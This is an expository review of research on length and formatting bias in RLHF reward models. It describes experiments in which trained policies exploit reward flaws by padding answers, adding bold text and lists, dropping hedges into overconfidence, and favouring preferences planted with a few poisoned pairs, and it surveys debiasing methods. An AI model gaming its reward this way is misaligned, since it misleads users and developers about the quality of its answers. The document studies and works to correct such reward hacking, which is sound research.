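Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy and find that it rises with word count. On this account, length affects a judgment mainly because longer answers contain more information.

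To test the idea, the researchers used GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them. An answer pasted three times in a row won less than half the time against a single copy. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, so GPT-4 didn't simply reward word count. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, detailed answers won 65.8% of the time and deliberately concise ones won only 16.0%.

Hu and colleagues also asked 25 technology workers with expertise in language models to judge these answers. They chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%. GPT-4 wrote the detailed answers under instructions to cover all relevant aspects of the question. In the experiment where most people preferred the shorter version, GPT-4o had lengthened existing answers under instructions to change nothing else. People may well like longer answers when the extra words contain something useful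 and dislike them when they don't.

If so, removing the effect of length from a comparison can also remove something people value. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which predicts how answers would compare at equal lengths, gave the concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, more than three times the rate people gave them. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues replaced the usual opponent with an answer of similar length. People's preference for the detailed answers then fell from 61.6% to 56.0%, roughly halving their advantage over an even split. The remaining advantage presumably came from differences in content other than the amount of text.

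The information account can explain one result well that looks like length bias. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten public reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest. People mostly ranked the answers the same way, so the scores may reflect what people wanted, and they don't show that the models would reward padding.

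The account explains the counterfactual pairs less well. The verbose versions may have contained a little more information, but people usually chose the shorter ones. If the reward models favored the verbose versions for their information, they valued it more than people did, and a policy could exploit that as easily as a preference for length. GPT-4 sometimes made this mistake as a judge. In a task about whether a tweet was offensive, it chose an answer hundreds of words longer than the one people preferred.

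The math results are even harder to explain this way. DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its scores for the verbose solutions probably didn't reflect their additional explanation. The newer models gave lower scores to solutions that explained more. Hu and colleagues could attribute this to lower desirability, perhaps because 477 words is too long for a grade-school problem. But desirability is supposed to include correctness, and the newer models sometimes ranked a wrong solution above the verbose correct one.

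The theory may also be able to explain any result. When GPT-4 wrote answers in different length ranges and judged them against its ordinary ones, the win rate rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words. The entropy measure rose throughout. Hu and colleagues conclude that the longest answers had become less desirable, for example by being less consistent. That is plausible, but unless researchers measure desirability separately, they can attribute any long answer's loss to lower desirability.

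The judge in the repetition test was a language model, so the result may not apply to people. In the peer-review experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, people gave higher scores to reviews padded with repeated material. That repetition was much less obvious than three copies of the same text, which may be why it raised scores. Hu and colleagues didn't report giving the tripled answers to the ten reward models. Doing so would be a simple test of whether those models reward length that adds no new information.

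Fein and colleagues lengthened only the correct math solutions, so DeBERTa's preference for length made it look more accurate. They did not compare concise correct solutions with verbose incorrect ones. In that comparison, a reward model that relied on length would choose the wrong answer.

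## Training experiments: when the policy exploits the preference

A reward model's length preference affects users only once a system uses the model to pick answers or train a policy. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained policies on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, the three datasets whose length imbalance they had measured. They started with 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already learned to imitate good answers, and trained each one with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time, and separately with DPO.

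| Dataset | Average tokens before training | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 68 |

Answers got longer in all six runs. The test cut answers off at about 256 tokens. After PPO, the Stack policy almost always reached that limit, so the table probably understates how much longer its answers became.

PPO could improve an answer while also padding it. One WebGPT question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The starting policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then added seven sentences of explanation, some of them wrong about how magnets work. The answer's length doesn't show how much of the change was improvement and how much was padding.

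### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues separated the two with a measure they call non-length reward gain. They sorted answers into groups by length, 20 tokens wide, and asked how much the average score rose within each group. Here is an invented example with only two groups:

| Answer length | Share before | Average score before | Share after | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
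| About 100 tokens | 80% | 0 | 20% | 0.1 |
| About 200 tokens | 20% | 1.0 | 80% | 1.1 |

The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. But at both 100 and 200 tokens, answers score only 0.1 more than answers of the same length did before. The non-length gain is therefore 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 86% comes from the policy writing 200-token answers more often.

In the real runs, the share of the reward gain not due to length was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as those before it, which left little to compare in most length groups. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β, which kept the lengths closer together, the share rose to only 15%. Stack's higher share partly reflects its token limit, since a policy that starts at 203 tokens can't gain much by writing more.

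A low share means that the policy earned little extra reward by writing better answers of the same length. It doesn't prove that the policy was padding. If a policy learns to add a missing step to its instructions, the improved answer moves into a longer group, and the measure counts the improvement as length.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, described a similar problem using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their reward model's scores rose strongly with length across 4,000 answers, although preferred answers in that dataset are only about three words longer than rejected ones on average. Some of that correlation may come from differences between prompts.

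### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and trained policies on length alone. The reward was

1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, one of 100 tokens scores 0.64, and one of 230 tokens scores 0.53, so the policy had a reason to write somewhat more but not to write endlessly.

They compared each policy with its starting policy on 500 prompts. OpenAI models, prompted to choose between two answers, served as simulated raters. The table gives win rates against the starting policy, with average length in tokens in brackets.

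| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the judges' win rates couldn't distinguish a policy trained on human preferences from one trained to hit a word count.

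Singhal and colleagues raise the possibility that the judges favor length themselves, in which case both policies exploited the same flaw and neither improved. This would explain the Stack results well, since every method there produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time, but not the results on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the longest of eight untrained answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than chance, while the policy trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty made answers much longer and eliminated the advantage.

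Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the improvement. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, as it would if it produced repetition or gibberish. The easiest way to reach the target length is then to write more of the kind of text it already writes, which means adding detail. If they're right, the length reward produced some real improvement by accident. The result still reflects poorly on the reward models of the time, which were trained on thousands of human judgments and did no better than a formula that scored only length.

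### Length-controlled evaluation

Length-controlled evaluation tries to remove the judge's taste for length from a win rate. In simplified form, the regression behind Length-Controlled AlpacaEval is

P(new policy wins) = σ(a + b × d)

where d is how much longer the new policy's answer is, b is the judge's preference for length, and a is whatever advantage remains when the lengths are equal. If a is 0.1 and the length term averages about 0.5, the policy wins roughly 65% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is σ(0.1), or 52%. Most of its apparent improvement came with the extra length.

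When a policy has just been through RLHF, nearly all its answers may be 100 tokens longer than its opponent's. The correction then has few comparisons near d = 0, so its prediction for equal lengths is an extrapolation. Like style control, the correction may also remove credit for useful content that takes up space. A raw win rate has the opposite problem of giving credit for length itself, so it makes sense to report both.

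### Planting a preference on purpose

Nobody knows how strong the raters' length preference was in ordinary preference data. Researchers can instead add a preference of known size to the data and track it through training. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) did this with bold text and lists.

They started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labeled, and removed every example containing the format they meant to plant. Then they added a few pairs in which the two answers were identical except that only the winner had the format. They tested each reward model on 200 similar pairs.

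| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chose the version with bold | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.14%, or at most about 100 pairs, was enough to turn indifference to lists into a clear preference for them, but it made no reliable difference for bold.

Policies exploited these preferences. When best-of-n sampling used a reward model with both preferences planted, raising n from 1 to 256 increased the share of answers containing bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share containing lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model without planted pairs, but usually by less than with the reward models with planted pairs.

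Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues began with a policy that almost never used bold and trained it in three ways on the same 60,000 prompts. Two of these were offline DPO, which used all the prompts in one round, and online iterative DPO, which split training into three rounds. In each online round, the current policy generated new answers for the reward model to label.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
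|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

Sampling new answers each round helps a policy exploit a preference because a reward model can only favor what the policy writes. When only 0.4% of answers contain bold text, there are few to favor. After one round more answers contain it, and the next round can increase the share further. Zhang and colleagues also reset the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy after each round. For the ideal policy, three such rounds at a given β change the odds as much as a single round at a third of that β, so the overall penalty was weaker than the value of β suggests.

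The planted pairs don't explain the whole increase. Another team trained the same starting policy with iterative DPO and a reward model fitted to ordinary preference data, with no planted pairs, and 41.5% of that policy's answers contained bold. Ordinary data evidently already carries a substantial format preference. The headline figure of "less than 1%" also describes the reward models better than the policies, because most of the policy runs used reward models with 1.4% to 2.1% planted data, and only two of the iterative DPO runs stayed below 1%.

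Controlling for length does not remove a judge's preference for formatting. In the same runs, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1% over the three rounds of iterative DPO, while its answers filled up with bold text and lists. Some of that gain may be real, but a GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval, and in Zhang and colleagues' own test GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

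### Why random errors do less damage

Wu also corrupted labels, but had to corrupt far more of them to get a large effect. In a separate experiment from the one on choice blindness, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs after swapping the winner and loser in a random fraction. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for a small model (DeBERTa, 86 million parameters), while halving it for a larger one (Gemma, 2 billion) required swapping 33%.

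The figure for the small model is roughly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If raters would split 90–10 on a pair, swapping 16% of labels changes the split to about 77–23 and reduces the score gap from 2.2 to 1.2. The larger model did better than the formula predicts.

Corrupting under 1% of the data was enough in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, while the other experiment took a sixth to a third. The kind of corruption accounts for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' planted pairs all favored lists, while random label swaps have no consistent direction and mostly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues had also deleted the other examples with lists, so the few hundred planted pairs were nearly all the evidence the reward model had about lists. The experiments also measured different things. A few hundred list pairs wouldn't halve the score gap across a whole dataset, and swapping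 16% of labels at random wouldn't make a reward model prefer lists.

Wu has direct evidence that the effect of swapping labels depends on which ones are swapped, as well as how many. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal. Swapping the same number on the pairs with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If raters err mainly on close calls, a given error rate may do more harm than the random-swap curve suggests. But the test is harsher than real rating, because it reversed every close pair, and a rater who guesses would get half of them right.

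Neither experiment planted a length preference, and I would not assume the 1% figure applies to length. Almost every ordinary pair differs in length, so planted pairs would have to outweigh all the others. If the longer answer wins exactly half the time in a dataset, and new pairs in which it always wins are added until they make up 0.7% of the total, its overall win rate rises to 50.35%. That gives a simple reward model a score gap of about 0.014, compared with 0.12 in the hypothetical fatigue example. A flexible reward model might learn more from pairs that differ only in length, but someone would have to test it.

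If tired raters click at random, their labels would resemble Wu's swaps. If they consistently pick the shorter answer, their labels would resemble the planted pairs, except that the rest of the data would dilute them.

Random labeling errors might still increase a length preference indirectly. In Wu's models, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, which Wu interprets as growing reliance on surface features. But these correlations are pooled across prompts, so they could rise simply because noise shrinks the score gaps between responses to the same prompt while leaving the differences between prompts unchanged.

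Wu also tested how corrupted reward models affect best-of-n sampling, using the clean reward model's score as a proxy for true quality. Choosing the best of 64 answers with the clean model raised that score by 0.335. Choosing with a model trained on half-swapped labels did not raise it at all. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with n, because the highest of 64 scores beats the highest of eight, so a developer who tracked only those scores would not have seen that quality had stopped improving.

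### Ensembles that agree on the wrong thing

Averaging several reward models removes only the errors they don't share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models share errors about length. To make the models differ more, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fitted reward models to each, rather than fitting five reward models to one language model.

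Given 16 answers to the same prompt, two reward models built from different language models disagreed on the best answer more than half the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models improved best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, raising its win rate against the starting policy from 85.3% with a single reward model to 90%, according to a larger reward model.

But all five models gave longer summaries higher scores. After PPO against the ensemble, the policy's summaries were twice as long as before and copied more of the original post. Preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and far shorter than the policy's summaries after training. Similarly, in a dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists, but after training roughly half of the policy's answers were.

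Eisenstein and colleagues explain this as extrapolation. Reward models trained from different seeds give different scores to cases near their training data, where the right answer is uncertain. Policy training moves the outputs well outside that range, to summaries longer than any the raters compared, where all the reward models extend the same slight trend. The similarity of their scores looks like confidence, but no human comparisons of summaries that long support it.

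One of their tasks made outputs shorter. The policy summarized news articles, and the reward was a model's estimate of whether the article supported the summary. The summaries quickly became shorter and stopped including numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these summaries higher scores. The policy did exploit a reward for brevity, but that reward came from a dataset of logical inference labels, not from human rankings of the summaries, so the case isn't evidence that raters prefer short ones.

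### Newer reward models

These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and developers have since worked on removing length preferences from reward models, but the problem persists. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 policies against Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model from 2025, using prompts from the 140,000 Arena conversations. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

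| Policy | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B after | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-8B before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B after | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |

Answers at least doubled in length on both benchmarks. The smaller policy improved greatly on one benchmark and got worse on the other, so whether that training run succeeded depends on which benchmark is used. The extra length doesn't seem to have been necessary, because a version of the 8B policy trained with a length penalty scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with 1,178 tokens.

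*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports much less growth in length with the same reward model. Output from the Qwen3-4B policy grew from 3,792 tokens to 4,207 (11%), and output from a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, grew from 6,571 to 7,199 (10%).

The most likely reason for the contrast is that Weng and colleagues' policies reason before they answer, and the token counts include the reasoning. The Qwen total rose by 415 tokens, enough for a 400-token visible answer to have doubled, so these runs don't show that the part users read stayed short. The policies also had less room to lengthen their outputs, which were capped at 8,192 tokens. GLM-4.7-Flash was at 80% of that cap before training began. The prompts and algorithm were different too, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause.

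Weng and colleagues repeated the Qwen run with two other rewards, both from a language model judge, one of which used a rubric. Length rose by 12% and 9%. Three quite different rewards thus produced about the same growth, which may come more from the setup than from a flaw in any one reward, although all three could share a bias toward length.

### When a policy changes its length

The covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues proved for bounded features makes sense of much of this. For gentle training, and for answers to a single prompt, it becomes

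change in average length ≈ ρ × s(length) × s(reward) / β

where ρ is the within-prompt correlation between score and length, and s is the standard deviation among the starting policy's answers. None of the runs above was gentle enough for the formula to predict token counts, but each term corresponds to something the experiments varied.

The correlation ρ between reward and length determines which way training pushes length. In Singhal and colleagues' reward models it was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack, and all three policies wrote longer answers. They also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where a short refusal is often the safest answer. Its correlation was about −0.3, and PPO didn't lengthen the answers. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on general instructions had an average absolute correlation of only 0.10, so a correlation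 of 0.72 pushes length about seven times as strongly, other things being equal.

The same condition holds when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. According to a derivation in *Cliff* (2026), GRPO then lengthens answers only if the policy's correct answers are already longer than its incorrect ones. An increase in length is therefore not in itself a sign of reward hacking.

The training algorithm can also introduce a length bias. Standard GRPO divides each answer's influence by its length, so it punishes a long bad answer less per token than a short bad one. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how training only on bad answers therefore encourages longer outputs, while training only on good ones favors shorter outputs. The objective Li and colleagues give doesn't include this division, so this bias probably doesn't explain the doubling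 they report.

The effect of β was less consistent. When Singhal and colleagues raised it from 0.04 to 0.12, average length after training on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120, only 20 more than before training. The reward gain also fell, from 0.82 to 0.20, and most of the remaining gain still came from length. On RLCD, tripling β barely changed the average length, which was 97 tokens instead of 94.

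Room to change length enters through s(length), and through any cap on tokens, such as the limits in the Stack and GLM-4.7-Flash runs.

How much a policy lengthens its answers also depends on what else raises the score. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data by length, the policy's answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's. The researchers suspect that technical answers offered other features that were easy to learn. The other features a policy learns aren't necessarily good ones. The harmlessness policy's answers didn't get longer, but they eventually started to look strange. In Weng and colleagues' run with the Skywork reward model, GLM-4.7-Flash's outputs became only a tenth longer, but its creative writing score rose from 47.5 to 80.6 while its score on following precise instructions fell from 53.0 to 40.1.

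## What happens when the length preference is removed

Researchers can test whether a possible source of a reward model's length preference matters by removing it. If the preference comes only from longer answers winning more often in the labels, making longer and shorter answers win equally often should eliminate it with little loss of accuracy. If length is a proxy for quality, accuracy should fall along with the preference. If the preference survives, the imbalance wasn't its only source. Most researchers who tried this wanted to fix the bias rather than explain it, but their results are also evidence about its cause.

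### Balancing the data

The simplest fix is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference in steps of 10 tokens. If, for example, the winner was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped the surplus. They then trained a new reward model and measured its accuracy and its within-prompt correlation with length.

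| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, ordinary | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the length preference, but the model's accuracy fell by nearly nine points to 52.6%. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time. That is less than six points above chance, so losing length alone doesn't explain the drop. The model may also have lost features that usually accompany length, such as detail, or having fewer pairs may have lowered its accuracy. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) balanced WebGPT for a different 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell only about three points, from 62.2% to 59.1%, so balancing doesn't always cause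 such a large drop.

The correlation barely moved on RLCD, which suggests that the overall imbalance wasn't its main source. The better answers in RLCD came from a prompt that asked for helpfulness. A reward model that rewards helpful detail will score longer answers higher even if length itself doesn't affect the score. The 10-token steps may also have been too coarse for answers that average 45 tokens.

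The policies trained on balanced data are more informative than the correlations. On Stack, the policy wrote shorter answers than its starting point did, and simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's 57% of the time, so much of the usual length was evidently unnecessary. Bu and colleagues' balanced WebGPT policy also wrote less than its starting policy, 125 tokens instead of 198, but GPT-4o preferred its answers in only 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and preferred the ordinary policy's in 45%, which looks like overcorrection. Both sets of judges were language models, which may be biased toward longer answers, so the Stack result is more convincing.

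Singhal and colleagues also tried adding training pairs in which an answer to the question was preferred to an answer to a different question. This cut the length correlation on all three datasets, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without reducing accuracy. Despite the lower correlation, the policy trained this way on RLCD wrote longer answers than the ordinary policy, at 112 tokens compared with 94.

### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

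Balancing can't show whether raters liked length itself or something that came with it, because the two still occur together in the remaining pairs. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces new pairs that separate them.

They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites kept the content but changed the length, for instance by adding or cutting filler. Others kept the length but made the content worse, for instance by removing or replacing details.

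One way to test a reward model for length bias is to shorten the longer answer in a pair to match the other. If the model preferred a 300-word answer to a 100-word one but switches when the longer answer is cut to 100 words, its original preference probably depended on length. Kim and colleagues flagged a pair when more than half of these equal-length comparisons reversed the preference, and they flagged 47.4% of pairs. They tested a small reward model on pairs selected because the longer answer had won, so the figure doesn't mean that raters were biased in nearly half of their choices.

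For each flagged pair, the researchers added a training pair in which the original short answer beats the shortened long answer. They also added pairs in which an original answer beats a degraded version of the same length. No person checked the new labels. If shortening removed something useful, the reward model would learn to reject good content. An automatic filter screened the rewrites for such losses but discarded only about 1% of them.

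Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward model on Chatbot Arena votes in which the visitor had chosen a clearly shorter answer. The model agreed with 49.3% of these votes, up from 24.9% before retraining. A strong brevity bias would have raised agreement well above 50%, so the new labels don't seem to have created one. But both this result and the model's 50.6% average on the first version of the RewardBench benchmark are about what random guessing would produce.

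The policy results are more impressive. PPO with the retrained reward model produced answers 45% shorter than PPO with the ordinary one. It also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19.0% to 37.2% and the raw win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%. The raw win rate matters because it includes no correction in favor of short answers. The judge was again a language model, but any bias it had toward long answers would have made this improvement harder to achieve.

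### A separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept the original pairs and changed the reward model. Theirs outputs two numbers for each answer:

total score = quality score + length score

Training fits the sum of a length score and a quality score to the raters' choices. An extra loss term pushes the length score to correlate with the answer's length and pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero. Engineers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

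On a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. If the quality score is really independent of length, the raters' choices in this dataset can't have depended much on length.

The quality score still seems to depend somewhat on length, judging by its accuracy on different kinds of pairs. It was right 82.4% of the time when raters had chosen the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. Since raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, the quality score must have favored the longer answer in about 73% of them, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. Some of the excess over the raters' 66% is normal, because even an unbiased model turns a slight preference into a definite choice. But Chen and colleagues minimized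 a correlation calculated across answers to different prompts, which can reach zero even if the score still favors longer answers to the same prompt.

At a given length, policies trained on the quality score did better than policies trained with a length penalty. Eight college students who compared answers of similar length agreed with GPT-4 about this. The students were instructed to value brevity, but the similar lengths limit how much that could have affected their judgments.

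Other researchers had less success with the method. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on their own language model, the policy's answers were half as long as the starting policy's, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 17.0% to 12.2%. The policy trained on rewritten pairs wrote answers of nearly the same length but had a win rate of 37.2%, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding brevity. Policies trained with different corrected reward models can write similarly short answers of very different quality.

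### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected reward scores for length without any retraining. They plotted the score of every available answer against its length, fitted a smooth curve, and subtracted the curve's value from each score. Suppose the curve shows an average score of 1.0 for answers of about 100 words and 1.8 for answers of about 200 words. Before the correction, a 200-word answer that scores 2.0 ranks above a 100-word answer that scores 1.5. After it, they score 0.2 and 0.5, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

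The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, it removes reward they deserve. Huang and colleagues therefore allow engineers to subtract only part of the curve.

The correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models. The researchers also used corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO, which improved length-controlled win rates by 7 to 10 points in all four combinations of policy and reward model they tried. The effect on response length depended on the starting policy. With one reward model, Llama 3 8B wrote slightly less after training than before (1,867 characters instead of 1,967), while Gemma 2 9B wrote more (1,798 instead of 1,521).

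*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) fits the curve during training. A small network learns to predict the reward from length alone, and the reward model learns to predict raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Training alternates between the two every eight steps. On Anthropic's data, the predicted reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or fell slightly.

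Their reward model was 73.6% accurate when raters had chosen the longer answer and 65.7% accurate when they hadn't, a smaller gap than ODIN's. Such figures can be used to estimate how often each model favors the longer answer.

| Share of pairs in which the longer answer comes out ahead | Volunteers' conversations | Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | 66% | 58% |
| Ordinary reward model | 78% | 65% |
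| ODIN's quality score | 73% | 63% |
| Fitted curve during training | – | 57% |

The ordinary reward models favored longer answers more often than raters did, and Zhao and colleagues' correction lowered the rate to about the raters' own. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%, so the extra preference for length had contributed little to predicting choices. After DPO with labels from the corrected model, answer length fell from 254 tokens to 174, and the raw win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have some legitimate preference for longer answers, in which case a correlation of exactly zero is the wrong target.

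### When the question calls for a longer answer

Bu and colleagues center their argument on that objection. They say that a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. A correction that treats length the same way for every question will therefore take away credit that longer answers deserve on some questions to stop padding on others.

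Their reward model also has a quality score and a length score, but it keeps both:

total score = quality score + w × length score

The weight w depends only on the prompt, so the model can learn to reward length for some questions and ignore it for others. On WebGPT this model was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model and 57.9% for ODIN. The table shows how policies trained on WebGPT compared with the ordinary PPO policy, whose answers averaged 261 tokens. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

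| Policy | Average tokens | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 198 | 16% | 50% |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |

Among the corrected policies, the longer ones won more often. A bias toward longer responses in GPT-4o could explain some of this, but not all of the results, because the 228-token policy beat the 261-token one and the starting policy did worst.

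Bu and colleagues report that ODIN got 45% of "length-sensitive" pairs wrong, against 19% for the ordinary model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they call a pair length-sensitive if the longer answer won and length-neutral if the shorter one won, so one question could appear in both groups. Any model that relies less on length will lose accuracy on the first group and gain it on the second, whether or not questions differ in the length they need.

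A separate check avoids this problem. The correlation between people's ratings and length varied across four categories of forum posts, including academic, cooking and legal advice. The prompt-weighted model's reliance on length followed that variation more closely than ODIN's did, though four categories are not many. The prompt-weighted model was also more accurate than balancing and ODIN in all five settings that Bu and colleagues tested, but it was more accurate than the ordinary reward model in only two.

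The right length depends most clearly on the prompt when a user asks for a particular length. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* reports that fine-tuned language models often fail to follow such requests, and proposes a reward model that separates stated length requirements from the content people prefer.

The argument that suitable length varies by prompt is hard to dispute, and it explains why uniform corrections can overcorrect. But weighting length by prompt doesn't stop reward hacking, because the policy can still raise its score by padding its answer to any question where the length weight w is high.

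### Penalizing length during training

Engineers can also subtract from the reward for every token while the policy trains, without changing the reward model. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. When Singhal and colleagues tried one, reward did not rise on WebGPT or Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 44% of the time.

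A constant per-token penalty overcorrects for long answers if the bias follows Zhao and colleagues' curve. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 per token cancels the bias among short answers, but it also puts a 300-token answer two points behind an equally good 100-token answer that the reward model had scored the same, which creates a strong brevity bias. Huang and colleagues found that a fixed penalty did make reward models prefer shorter outputs. Reward models also use different scales, so a penalty that was too strong for some had no effect on others.

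Even a penalty that shortens answers by a modest amount can change something else. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model and used the reward

reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They repeated each run with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
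| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple-choice questions | Unchanged | Unchanged |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training with the penalty made the policy express more confidence, but that confidence became a less reliable sign of correctness and the policy made more factual errors. After training without the penalty, confidence and accuracy were the same as before RLHF, so the penalty caused the change.

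Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Their explanation is that several features raise the reward, and when engineers stop one of them from doing so, training reinforces the others more. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give lower scores to uncertain openings, so a policy trained with a length penalty is discouraged from hedging in two ways.

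The fall in factual accuracy is harder to explain. Multiple-choice scores held steady, which suggests that the policy retained the facts but became worse at producing them in free-form answers. It might have left out reasoning that used to help. If so, the penalty caused overconfidence and missing content as separate problems, and the experiment can't show that one led to the other. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

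Not every other bias grew. The policy gave in to users' mistaken views about as often as before, which is mildly surprising because Lamparth and colleagues had found that sycophancy and length can be correlated. Among 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Such a correlation makes it possible, but not certain, that a policy will substitute one bias for the other.

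### Why a fixed dataset can't identify the outcome

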